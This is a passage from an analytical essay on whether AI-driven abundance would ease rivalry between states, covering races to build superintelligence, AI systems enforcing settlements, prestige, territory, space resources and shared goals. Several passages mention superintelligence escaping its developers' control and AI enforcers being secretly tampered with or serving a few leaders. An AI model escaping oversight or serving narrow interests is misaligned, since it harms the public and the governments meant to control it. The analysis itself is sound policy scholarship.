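With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They also expect an ASI project to be easier to monitor than ordinary AI because it would need enormous data centres. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power.

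The conclusion depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. If a successful solo race were worth 9, a state should hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. If it were worth 11, the state should race whatever its rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a table like this to represent the view they oppose, with racing alone worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and holding back alone 0. They reject those payoffs because a race would make catastrophe more likely for everyone, including the winner, and because winning may not bring domination.

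Governments may not see it that way. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance that ASI would escape their control and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about the effects of greater wealth. In his first model of the race between the United States and China, cooperation gives both countries the most growth, yet each does best by sabotaging the other. New "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first all make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that threaten both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. Root's models and Katzke and Futerman's argument both suggest that shared danger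 gives states a stronger reason for restraint than shared wealth does.

### Letting AI systems enforce a settlement

Some researchers think AI systems could serve as the court that rival powers lack. On this view, AI systems that already ran much of each country's economy and armed forces would enforce a settlement with weapons that both governments had placed under their control. Forethought proposed a similar joint force, but these AI systems would also negotiate the settlement, and could check each side's secrets without revealing them to the other.

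In the example of A and B, such an enforcer could hold B to its promise of 45 units a year. It could also settle disputes over things that can't be divided. Powell points out that two states would both rather draw lots for a prize, with the same odds as in a war, than fight for it. The loser could normally refuse to hand over the prize, but an enforcer could compel it to.

Each side would have to trust the system, but inspecting an AI model does not reliably show how it will behave, and one country might secretly tamper with a system the two had trained together. Supporters reply that the checks need not be perfect, because each government would compare the deal with preventive war or being hopelessly outgunned within months.

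Timing may be a greater difficulty, since B would have little reason to accept an enforcer once it had a decisive lead. The terms would also reflect each side's strength when they signed, and a permanent enforcer would make those terms permanent. A could get 45 units this year but could expect no more than 28 next year. If the AI systems were loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could divide the world among themselves at everyone else's expense.

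## Prestige and rank

An enforcer that both powers trusted could protect State A from attack and make State B deliver what it had promised, but it could not make both rank first. If A still minded being overtaken once it was safe, prestige would be an obvious reason.

### Three kinds of scarcity

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth had disappointed people in rich countries. He introduces the idea in the part titled "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", where he argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership.

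Hirsch never defined "positional good" neatly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good*, reconstructs a definition from his examples: scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all, at least for some years, without a loss of quality. Hirsch gives three reasons why supply might be fixed. The first is physical, since nobody can paint another Old Master. The second is that people value some things because they are scarce, so a status symbol loses its appeal as more people acquire it. The third is crowding. Tourists may love an undiscovered beach for its own sake, but the beach loses that quality as more of them arrive. Hirsch thought leadership could be crowded too, because people enjoy sharing it less than holding it alone.

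In the narrower sense, a positional good is one whose value depends on others having less of it, so only things that people value for their scarcity qualify. Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's wider class "fixed supply goods". The distinction matters because people will compete for a fixed supply good even if none of them cares about status. For example, two governments that don't care about status might still both want the same strait.

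First place in a technology is positional in the narrow sense. Only one country can make the best computer chips, however good every country's chips become.

A permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council brings prestige and a veto, which a government might want for practical reasons. There are five such seats, and each holder can block the Charter amendment needed to create a sixth. The seats are scarce partly because their holders prize exclusiveness, which new permanent members would reduce, and partly because of crowding, since new members with vetoes would make it harder for the Council to decide anything.

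There is no fixed limit on how many countries can land a spacecraft on the Moon. India became the fourth to manage a soft landing in 2023 and Japan the fifth in 2024, and both celebrated. If abundance made rockets as cheap as Hassabis expects, dozens of countries could do the same, but a landing would then bring each of them little prestige. Good landing sites near ice would still be physically scarce.

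Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, thinks Hirsch's definition is far too broad and complains that Hirsch never shows why positional scarcity is a problem to solve rather than a fact people should learn to live with. Not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, but most people manage without one, just as most states manage without a permanent seat on the Security Council. But a few states are strong enough to fight over their rank, and it matters a great deal whether they can accept second place.

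### Why growth might intensify the contest

Randall Schweller's chapter *Realism and the Present Great Power System* (in Kapstein and Mastanduno's *Unipolar Politics*, 1999) applies Hirsch's idea to states. He lists prestige, leadership and even a trade surplus among the goods that states cannot all have at once. He expects growth to intensify rivalry because it gives states more to spend on these goods without increasing the supply.

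Hirsch compared part of this process to an auction. Suppose three states have outputs of 100, 80 and 50, and each will spend up to 1% of its output on a showpiece such as a space station. The richest can win by spending slightly more than 0.8, the most the second-richest will pay. If all three outputs grow a thousandfold, winning costs slightly more than 800, and their ranking is the same. If the states then decide they can spare 10%, winning costs slightly more than 8,000.

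The share might well rise in this way. Hirsch thought that once growth had met people's basic needs, they would want goods that growth could not multiply. In the earlier arms calculation, states whose material wants could be satisfied likewise spent a rising share of their output on a contest for a fixed prize.

Schweller describes three channels through which growth can lead to conflict: keeping up with others, relative deprivation, and a mismatch between a state's power and its standing.

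States can compete to keep up with each other without any of them changing rank. Brazil had grown rich on coffee and rubber, and in 1907 it began building two of the world's most powerful battleships in British yards. Argentina ordered two from American yards, and Chile ordered two from Britain. None of the three gained a lasting lead. Brazil had bought the most modern battleships available while still flogging its sailors, and in 1910 sailors on the new ships mutinied against the practice. Fear played a part as well as pride, since Argentina had reason to worry about Brazilian guns in the River Plate.

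A state suffers relative deprivation when it gets less than it believes it is due, even if it has more than before. Germany was richer and stronger in 1905 than ever, but its leaders compared its standing with that of Britain and France. When France tried to tighten its hold on Morocco without consulting them, they provoked a crisis, and another in 1911. Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019) discuss this case at length in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, where they review Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017). Joslyn Barnhart writes that Germany had no interest in acquiring Morocco but wanted Britain and France to treat it as an equal.

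Japan industrialised quickly in the late nineteenth century, but its international standing lagged behind its power. Jack Levy and a co-author argue that Japan fought China in 1894–95 mainly to gain recognition as a great power. Japan won, but the United States went on denying it equal status for decades. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* examines why, and suggests that a government may refuse such a claim because it is anxious about its own position, because the claim conflicts with its other interests, or because granting it would undermine ideas that support order at home and abroad. Greater wealth would not obviously remove any of these reasons.

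States may spend to keep up with one another even when all grow at the same rate, but a mismatch between a state's rank in output and its standing requires uneven growth. Suppose B ranks fifth among ten states in both output and standing. If all ten grow a thousandfold, B is still fifth in both. If AGI takes B to first in output within five years while other governments still treat it as fifth, B has reason to resent the four-place gap. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, in *Status in World Politics*, note that a family of older theories about shifts in power starts from this kind of uneven growth.

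Ordinary growth does not seem to have widened such gaps. Yu, in *Remeasuring Status*, compared states' capabilities with the diplomatic recognition they received between 1960 and 2015, using more than 1,500 observations, each of one country in one year. The mismatch generally shrank even as the world became several times richer. That counts against a simple version of Schweller's claim. But other governments had 55 years to adjust their opinions, and a state that benefited early from AGI might overtake its rivals within a few years.

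### What status has moved states to do

Renshon has tested the link between standing and conflict most systematically. He measures a state's standing by the diplomats other states send to it, giving more weight to those from high-ranking states. He then compares that standing with the state's military and economic capabilities. He does this within groups of peers, which he identifies from clusters in the diplomatic data, because a state like Mongolia does not measure itself against Britain.

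In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon (2016) finds that states with less standing than their capabilities would suggest were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. He also finds that both starting a conflict and winning one raised a state's standing over the next five and ten years. He therefore rejects the idea that states lash out in frustration when others deny them respect. He argues that they fight because a war is public, dramatic and hard to misread, so it can change many governments' opinions at once.

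The roundtable's reviewers admire this work but raise difficult questions. Barnhart notes that starting a conflict raised a state's standing almost as much as starting and winning one. Perhaps ambitious states pick opponents they can beat, which makes the effects of starting and winning hard to separate, or perhaps starting a fight signals what rank a state expects. Robert Trager suspects that some of the findings about whom dissatisfied states attack may follow from how dissatisfaction is defined. A dissatisfied state is one with more power than standing, so it would tend to face weaker opponents whatever its motives. Historical data also can't rule out a hidden cause, such as a loss of trust that leads governments both to withdraw diplomats and to fight. This is partly why Renshon also ran experiments, some with political and military leaders.

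According to a review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Marina Duque's more recent book, a network study, finds that a state's standing has gradually become detached from its material resources and now depends largely on its closeness to the Western core and its values. States that build nuclear weapons to win recognition rarely get it. If she is right, a thousandfold rise in output would bring a state much less prestige than its government expected. That might discourage expensive bids for rank, or it might leave a newly powerful state with the grievance that Renshon associates with war.

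It is harder to tell whether a state is acting from prestige or fear. Fearon traced Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo to worries about American missile defence. Barry O'Neill, writing in the same roundtable as Levy and colleagues, concludes that the torpedo and other weapons Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018 did not change the strategic situation, since neither Russia nor the United States could stop the other's missiles anyway. He thinks Putin probably valued the weapons for the prestige they brought Russia, not for their military use.

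A leader's own words may not show whether he is concerned with status or with power. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, told his colleagues that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would have to take second place among the powers. Renshon thinks Russia's leaders cared mostly about status in that crisis. Levy reads the same speech as a warning that Russia would lose influence and allow the balance of power to shift. He points out that Sazonov, reporting to the tsar the next day, said little about honour and much about Austrian domination of the Balkans.

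This uncertainty affects claims about how common wars for status are, because they depend on interpreting motives like Sazonov's. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow argues that the most aggressive states are rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony. Elsewhere, he judged standing to be the main motive in 58% of the wars in his data and security in 18%, but even scholars who agree that status matters find the 58% figure hard to believe.

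### When nobody knows who is first

States may always care about rank but fight over it only in some periods. Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, links these conflicts to the distribution of power. He starts from the premise, drawn from psychology and sociology, that people want status for its own sake, then compares periods with several great powers, with two, and with one. When the leading states are closely matched, each can plausibly claim a higher rank than the others accept, and they clash over these claims. When one is far ahead, the rest still want higher rank but have little hope of taking first place, so they have less reason to try.

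His example of a close contest is the Crimean War of 1853–56, which grew out of a quarrel over who would protect Christians in the Ottoman Empire. During the Cold War the two superpowers competed for first place in most parts of the world. After 1991 no other state came close to matching the United States, and the major powers competed with it much less directly.

In *Power Positions*, Hafner-Burton and Montgomery (2006) reach a compatible result by another method. They used states' memberships of international organisations between 1885 and 1992 to identify states in similar positions, and compared this with data on military disputes. Conflict was less common where differences in prestige were large, and more common where many states shared the same position. Nuno Monteiro disputes the general belief that a world with one dominant power is peaceful, because the United States was at war for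 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. But those wars were against much weaker states, and Wohlforth's claim is about war between great powers.

If Wohlforth is right, status competition would be most intense while two countries are level in a race to build AGI. In Forethought's model, that is also when they have the most to gain from a deal. A hundredfold lead, like those in many of Sytsma's simulations, might reduce competition for first place, but only by making the loser's military position hopeless.

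Wohlforth's argument also conflicts with Snidal's hope that more contenders would make states less concerned about relative gains. Each extra contender makes the ranking of states less clear, so adding contenders could ease fear while making competition for prestige worse.

### Paying for display

Many contests for rank involve spending rather than fighting. In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady argues that governments buy some things because they are expensive, the way some people buy watches. Economists call these Veblen goods, after Thorstein Veblen, who wrote about conspicuous consumption in 1899. Demand for a Veblen good rises with its price, even when a cheaper substitute would do the same job.

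Gilady asks whether spending on space programmes, advanced weapons and foreign aid makes sense given its stated purpose. She finds that some states own weapons they do not need and cannot maintain, and that some aid does little for the people who receive it. In earlier work she argued that strategic need could not explain why many states buy aircraft carriers. Thailand, for example, acquired a small one in 1997 and within about a decade had no working jets to fly from it.

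Her method is weak where analysts disagree about what a state needs. Spending that looks wasteful may serve a purpose that outsiders have missed, or it may placate an admiral or keep a shipyard open. But if she is broadly right, cheap production would not end spending on display. If AI-run factories could build aircraft carriers at a hundredth of today's price, carriers would stop impressing anyone, and governments would have to display something else that was still difficult to afford.

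The effort wasted on competing for rank would matter less in a rich world. Hirsch worried about people working harder and harder for the same relative place, but a state whose machines do the work gives up little by competing. How dangerous the competition is depends on which contests the state enters.

### More than one way to excel

Few states can rank high on any one scale, but there may be many scales on which to seek rank. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko study states using social identity theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people draw self-esteem from the groups they belong to. They argue that a state unhappy with its standing can imitate the states above it, compete with them directly, or try to excel at something else. *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003) interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy as an example of the third strategy. The Soviet Union could not match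 the West's economy, so he sought respect for it as the leader of a new and more peaceful international order.

A new scale for ranking states works only if other states accept it. O'Neill's definition of status requires members of a group to believe both that a trait is worthy of esteem and that those who have it deserve deference. Gorbachev won enormous admiration abroad, but other governments stopped deferring to a country whose economy was failing.

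Schweller also considers this escape from rivalry, using Germany as his example, and doubts that it will work. Germany's later conduct gives some support to both views. It is widely respected for its industry and its treatment of its own past, and shows no sign of wanting, as it did in 1914, to be Europe's leading military power. Yet it has also campaigned with Brazil, India and Japan for a permanent seat on the Security Council, which suggests that it still cares about traditional measures of rank despite its success on others.

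In a dissertation partly about American positions in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union, Beaumont argues that ambiguity about rank is a social good that states would be wise to protect. If one country has the better navy and another the better universities, both can believe they are ahead as long as it is unclear which counts for more. Wohlforth thinks almost the reverse, that an unclear order encourages challenges. Both could be right about different situations. Countries can all feel successful when it is unclear which measure matters, but if they all care about the same measure and it is unclear who leads, each contender has a reason to prove itself.

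Some status also comes from belonging to a group, which can admit new members without existing ones having to leave. Japan wanted recognition as one of the great powers, a less exclusive ambition than being first among them. The realist Hans Morgenthau recommended "status bribes" of this kind in the 1960s. They take few resources, but existing members may resist because each newcomer makes membership less exclusive.

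### Peaceful contests and painless losses

A contest for rank need not be dangerous, even if only one state can win it. The race to land people on the Moon was largely about prestige, and it killed far fewer people than a war would have. It was also public, dramatic and easy to judge, which are qualities that make war useful to a state seeking higher standing. If abundance made such projects affordable for every large state, they might replace some violent ways of showing off. But the rockets of the 1960s came out of missile programmes, and a contest in AI would also be hard to separate from military competition because the two would share technology.

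States also sometimes give up competing for status. In 1911 and 1912 Germany, unable to challenge Britain seriously at sea, abandoned the naval race and moved money back to its army, and relations between the two improved for a time. Levy concludes that one could make a strong case that Germany in these years was a great power unwilling to fight for status. Germany still went to war in 1914, so the example is better evidence about the naval race than about German restraint in general.

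Losing rank might also hurt less if people lose nothing else with it. High standing brings practical benefits because other governments defer to the state's wishes and consider its interests. If every country has cheap energy, medicine and materials, fewer favours from other governments are worth having. A government that wanted status only for these benefits should then care about it less. Citizens whose lives are improving might barely notice that their country has slipped from first to third.

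Governments already defend their rank at a financial loss. A British cabinet memo of 1952 opposed giving up the Falkland Islands on the grounds that the damage to prestige would be out of all proportion to the money saved. By the officials' own account, keeping the islands cost more than leaving, so they were not protecting Britain's welfare. Abundance would weaken whatever part of the desire for rank comes from its practical benefits, but it would give officials like these no new reason to give up such territory, and it would make keeping it easier to afford.

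### Whether AI leaves many scales or one

AI could create new ways for states to excel. One country might design the best chips, another build the best robots, and a third become known for the fairest rules on AI. People might also come to value things that machines can't supply in quantity, such as old cities, human athletes or a long record of keeping promises. Countries that would never lead in computing could rank high in these.

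But AI might also link national rankings that used to be separate. A country once needed different people and institutions in each field to excel in physics, medicine, shipbuilding and film. If the best AI systems do most of the work in these fields, the country that controls those systems could come first in all of them.

New scales of prestige let more powers come first at something, but only if the scales measure different things. If five powers are ranked on five unrelated scales, and each power is equally likely to come first on each scale, an average of 3.4 powers will lead on at least one. With ten unrelated scales, the average rises to 4.5. If a single ability decides every scale, only one power leads on any of them, however many scales there are.

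The more likely outcome depends heavily on who has access. If many countries can use equally good systems, AI will do little to distinguish them, and they will have to compete for prestige in other ways. If one country keeps the best systems to itself, the rest will also find it hard to console themselves with being good at something else. Other governments could try to catch up, or they could deny that achievements produced by machines deserve much respect. Denial would be cheaper and safer, but enough governments would have to agree, probably including some that still hoped to lead in AI themselves.

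## Territory and political influence

Governments that lose one contest for prestige can often find another, but there is no substitute for a particular island or the final say over a rule, and abundance would not create one. Abundance could still ease territorial disputes if states wanted land mainly for the income it brings.

### Land as a source of income

Conquest was once one of the few ways to grow rich. Korinek (2024) writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that before industrialization, land was the scarce factor of production and was worth far more in relative terms than it is today. Output in the advanced countries has since grown about twentyfold, mostly because of better technology. Nancy Stokey, cited in a Macmillan economics textbook, estimates that land's share of national income in England fell from 20% to 9% between 1780 and 1850, while capital's share rose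 from 35% to 44%.

Richard Rosecrance, in *The Rise of the Virtual State* (1999), argued that when wealth comes from skills, ideas and mobile capital, a state does better by trading than by taking land. Stephen Brooks, in *Producing Security* (2005), added that multinational companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader would capture only some of the stages. For example, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that no country could make computer chips alone without a massive short-term loss of output. An army that took Taiwan's chip factories intact would still need machines and materials from countries that might refuse to sell them.

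AI could weaken part of this argument. Invaders find it hard to exploit a skilled population partly because engineers can flee or work badly on purpose. If robots and AI systems ran the factories, an invader who captured them in working order would depend much less on anyone's cooperation. Defenders would then have good reason to make sure they could disable the machines.

Seizing land still brings a state little economic gain. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites work by Trammell and Patel, who put natural resources' share of income at less than 5% and say it has been fairly flat historically. If the share were 5% and a state with half the world's income seized a tenth of the world's natural resources from others, its income would rise by 1%, so a war would have to cost very little to be worth it.

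### When everything else is cheap

The share of income that goes to natural resources might not stay so low. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) notes that land, space, minerals and sunlight are in fixed supply. If machines can replace workers, labour and capital can both multiply, and these fixed resources may become the main limit on economic growth. Trammell and Patel think the resources' share of income could take a long time to rise much.

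Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when automation would make land more valuable. The answer depends on how much people spend on automated goods in total, which can rise even as each item gets cheaper. In the model:

rent on land = (β ÷ γ) × (M − spending on automated goods)

M is the economy's stock of ordinary resources, which people can either use directly or turn into automated goods. The ratio β ÷ γ measures how much people value land compared with using those resources directly. Suppose M is 100, the ratio is 1, and people spend 60 on automated goods, so land earns 40. Automation then cuts the cost of each automated good to a hundredth of what it was.

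| Items people buy after the fall in cost | Spending on automated goods | Rent on land | Land's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the fall) | 60 | 40 | 29% |
| 10 times as many | 6 | 94 | 48% |
| 100 times as many | 60 | 40 | 29% |
| 150 times as many | 90 | 10 | 9% |

If automation makes goods cheaper and people soon have all they want, they use the money they save to bid against each other for land. If the lower prices make them want far more goods, land loses value. The outcome depends on the same θ (theta) that sets how fast returns diminish. Rent rises if θ for automated goods is above 1, stays the same if it is 1, and falls if it is below 1. In one of Song's simulations, where the price of land could not exceed 10, automation raised the price by 7.1 when θ was 1.8 and lowered it by 3.7 when θ was 0.6.

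As in the arms race, wants that level off therefore give states less reason to fight for a larger share of output, but raise the value of things that growth can't multiply, such as land. With land's share at 48%, the conquest that added 1% to a state's income would instead add almost 10%.

A fixed stock of minerals could gain or lose value. Song compares two kinds of limit on computing power. When better technology got more out of each unit of a fixed stock, the rent on it fell from 64 to almost nothing. When the stock put a hard limit on output, the rent rose from 446 to 607. Better recycling and substitutes would move a mineral closer to the first case, where rent falls.

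Even very valuable land need not cause a war, since a rich state can rent or buy it. In the model, when the ratio is 1 and spending on automated goods is settled, each party uses a share of the land halfway between its share of purchasing power and its share of land ownership. If B has 90% of the purchasing power and owns half the land, its people will use 70% of the land. They would pay A's landowners well for this, but A's government might not like it.

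### Land wanted for security or for its meaning

States also want land for reasons unrelated to income. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, have farmland and streams that feed Israel's largest freshwater lake. Cheap desalination makes that water less important, but the heights also overlook northern Israel, so they keep their military value.

Losing territory such as a mountain pass can weaken a state in later bargaining. Powell's examples are the Golan Heights and Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. Money could make up for such a loss only if it bought an equally good defence, which might be possible if AI-guided sensors and drones made high ground less useful.

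Other land matters because of what it means to people. In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, Toft (2001) argues that an ethnic group's homeland is part of its identity, because controlling the land lets the group speak its language and practise its faith. She thinks groups will therefore risk their lives for a homeland with few resources. She argues that states worry more about physical survival, but that they too may keep worthless or costly land if they fear that letting one region leave will encourage others to follow.

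### Whether territory can be divided

Fearon considered whether some disputes lead to war because nobody can divide what is at stake. In his example, two sides bargain over $100, but each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

If the prize were instead a territory that can't be split, the state left without it would rather fight than accept nothing. But if the state that kept the territory paid the other any amount between $30 and $70, both would again be better off than in a war.

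Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. When modern leaders can't make such deals, Fearon thinks the obstacle is usually domestic politics, while Powell thinks it is the commitment problem.

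Toft objects that anyone who appeals to side payments must still explain why some people accept them and others don't. She lists Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens as groups that refused them. Her theory predicts war when a group demands independence and the state regards the territory as indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can make a deal.

Toft compares Moscow's dealings with Tatarstan and Chechnya between 1991 and 1994. Moscow worried about setting a precedent in both cases. The Tatars, who lived dispersed among other peoples, asked for more autonomy and got a settlement. The Chechens, who were concentrated in their homeland, demanded independence, and a war followed. Two cases can't rule out other explanations, and Toft does not test her theory against its rivals. But abundance would not obviously change either of her conditions, because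 it doesn't alter where people live or what precedent a secession would set.

### Taiwan and Jerusalem

China has all of these motives for claiming Taiwan. The island makes most of the world's advanced chips, it lies in the chain of islands between China's coast and the open Pacific, and Beijing treats unification as an unfinished national task. If AI helped China make equally good chips at home, the economic motive would largely disappear, but the other two would remain.

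Toft's theory fits Taiwan loosely. Most people there are of Han Chinese descent, so they are not an ethnic minority in her sense. But they are concentrated on an island they already govern, and Beijing has reason to worry about the example formal independence would set for Tibet and Xinjiang. Taiwan's governments have not declared formal independence, which may partly explain why there has been no war.

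Taiwan also gives Fearon's view some support, because its ambiguous status is itself a kind of division, in which Taipei governs and Beijing keeps its claim. Beijing has offered a more formal division under the slogan "one country, two systems". It promised Hong Kong the same arrangement and then tightened its control there, so people in Taiwan have good reason to doubt the offer. As Powell would expect, a division is harder to trust here than to design.

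Israel and Jordan each held part of Jerusalem from 1949 to 1967, and negotiators in 2000 discussed dividing the city again by neighbourhood. The hardest part to divide is the hilltop that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call al-Haram al-Sharif. An Islamic trust backed by Jordan runs the site, while Israel controls security. The two sides can share these duties without agreeing on who is sovereign, but the arrangement is tense, and each suspects the other of trying to change it.

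Scholars disagree about why such places seem indivisible. Powell cites Hassner, who thinks that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible and that disputed land comes to seem less divisible the longer a dispute lasts. Goddard thinks that whether a place seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. If Hassner is right, the parties' claims may harden while they wait for abundance to fund a settlement.

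### Buying out a claim

A vast surplus would let a state offer far more for a territory than anyone can today. But the territory's owner would be richer too, and might have less use for the money. Suppose the owner, A, would give up the territory today for a payment worth 11% of its wealth, and that the value it places on the territory never changes. The table shows the payment A would require as it grew richer, as a share of its wealth at the time.

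| A's wealth compared with today | Every unit valued equally | Logarithmic value (θ = 1) | Value with a ceiling (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 times | 2.2% | 11% | 100% |
| 9 times | 1.2% | 11% | 900% |
| 10 times | 1.1% | 11% | No payment is enough |

If every unit of wealth mattered equally, abundance would make the territory trivially cheap to buy. If the value of wealth is logarithmic, the price rises in proportion to A's wealth. If that value has a ceiling, an A ten times richer would gain so little from more money that no sum could make up for losing the territory, though B might be willing to give up nearly everything it owned to get it.

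A might still accept something other than money. Fearon mentions linking a dispute to other issues, and a state could trade its claim for other land, recognition or guaranteed access to a holy site. The surplus could also pay for the practical side of dividing the land, such as separate roads and water systems or new homes for people who wanted to move. That would help most where the two sides had already agreed in principle to divide it.

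### Whether space makes territory plentiful

If land on Earth is limited, states might look to space. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that launching a kilogram into space cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle but costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and that SpaceX hopes to reach about $10. The material orbiting the Sun is almost limitless by present standards, and less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth.

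Forethought warns that one state could use a temporary lead to seize most of these resources and so outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. If raw materials did not run short, capturing all the Sun's energy could raise output a billionfold. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system, which might be possible if the first to arrive could keep others out.

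Even a proportional division could make a lead permanent. Suppose one country produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, other countries will catch up. If it has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, they can copy its machines but will have far less energy to run them.

Even a state that lost most of the available resources could still be rich. If state A took 99.9% of the Sun's energy and left state B the rest, B would still have about a million times the sunlight that now reaches the whole Earth, and its people could have every material comfort. Going from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's full output takes about thirty doublings, and B would get about twenty of them.

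B would not be safe, though, because A would have 999 times as much. If the odds of winning a war were proportional to resources, as in the arms contest, B would have a one in a thousand chance. Abundant resources in space would therefore do much more to relieve the fear of poverty than the fear of domination. Growth could also exhaust them, since an economy that doubled every year would use up a billionfold expansion in about thirty years. Nor would they settle disputes over particular places, such as Jerusalem.

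States could agree on rules for claiming territory in space before anyone can seize much of it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars them from claiming sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it is unclear which private uses would violate it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests requiring international approval for large claims, perhaps only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Officials apparently don't take such proposals seriously, because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Their skepticism makes it hard to get the subject onto an agenda, but it may also mean that governments would think they were giving up little by signing an agreement.

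*Global Space Futures 2050* (2023) considers a new agreement between states unlikely, given worsening relations with China and Russia, though Cold War rivals signed several. It also describes a security dilemma. The United States depends on access to space but can't control it, and if it tried to dominate space to protect that access, its rivals would have reason to fear for their own.

### Influence does not grow with output

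Political influence is more strictly limited than land, because shares of the votes in an international body still add up to 100% even if output grows a thousandfold. If A has 60% of the votes and B has 40%, A wins every vote under simple majority rule, so B's share may give it no influence.

States that care most about different decisions can do better by dividing those decisions between them. Suppose state A values getting its way on AI rules at 9 and on shipping rules at 1, and state B's values are the reverse. If A decides both, it gets 10 and B gets nothing. If they toss a coin for each decision, each state can expect 5. If each decides the matter it cares about more, each gets 9.

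States can also divide influence over time. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This works less well if the first decision can't be undone. For example, a rule about who may settle other star systems could matter long after the treaty that contained it had expired.

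Abundance would lower the stakes of some decisions, because a country that loses a dispute over tariffs or royalties suffers less if its people are already rich. But AI could raise the stakes of other decisions by letting whoever writes the rules enforce them for a very long time.

### Goals without a limit

Some people hope that wealth will make those in power more generous, because they will run out of things to buy for themselves. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. As people grow richer, they will satisfy their easily met wants and spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they tire of most slowly. That could be helping others, but it could also be owning galaxies as collector's items, building ever more shrines to oneself, or having more galactic-scale art than a rival.

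Giving by today's billionaires offers only modest support for the hope that abundance would make states stop caring about relative position. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. Billionaires are not states, but the figure suggests that great wealth alone doesn't lead people to spend most of their money on others.

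A state with unlimited goals also has less reason to share. If it valued each additional galaxy as much as the last, it would be as content with an 80% chance of getting them all as with a guaranteed 80% of them.

### When two ideologies can both succeed

Two groups with very different values can sometimes both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Groups could also trade because one is more patient than the other, or more willing to accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

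The table shows how much of what they want two equally powerful sides could get. The percentages are illustrative.

| What A and B want | If they split everything evenly | With the best deal |
|---|---|---|
| A wants the Milky Way, B wants as many galaxies as possible | 50% each | Nearly 100% each |
| Both want as much as possible, and one kind of society would give each 90% of what it values | 50% each | 90% each |
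| Both want as much as possible and have no use for each other's societies | 50% each | 50% each |
| Each wants the other's system to exist nowhere | Neither succeeds | Only one can succeed |

The second case resembles their example of two groups, one that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom, who might build a society that is both blissful and wise. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that when both sides always want more, such a trade can at most double what they get, since each already had half.

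People with similar values can find it harder to trade than people with different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both care about worship but pray to different gods. Neither can use the other's temples, and each would find it easier to trade with someone who cared mainly about the environment.

If the United States and China each mainly want their own system to be secure at home, both can succeed. But if American leaders want democracy everywhere, or Chinese leaders believe that successful democracies abroad threaten the Communist Party's rule, more resources won't resolve their conflict.

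Power also affects these deals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that each side's share should reflect its chance of winning an all-or-nothing fight. If A has only a 10% chance, it might still get the whole Milky Way in the first case, because B can find almost as much elsewhere. In the third case, A would get 10%.

Shared goals can produce much larger gains, but mainly when many parties share them. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy and value some common project a thousandth as much as their private projects. If everyone switches to the common project, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth, so each is a thousand times better off. Two states with the same values would get only two thousandths of what they gave up. They would gain from switching only if each valued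 the common project more than half as much as its private one. In large groups, however, each member would prefer to let the others contribute.

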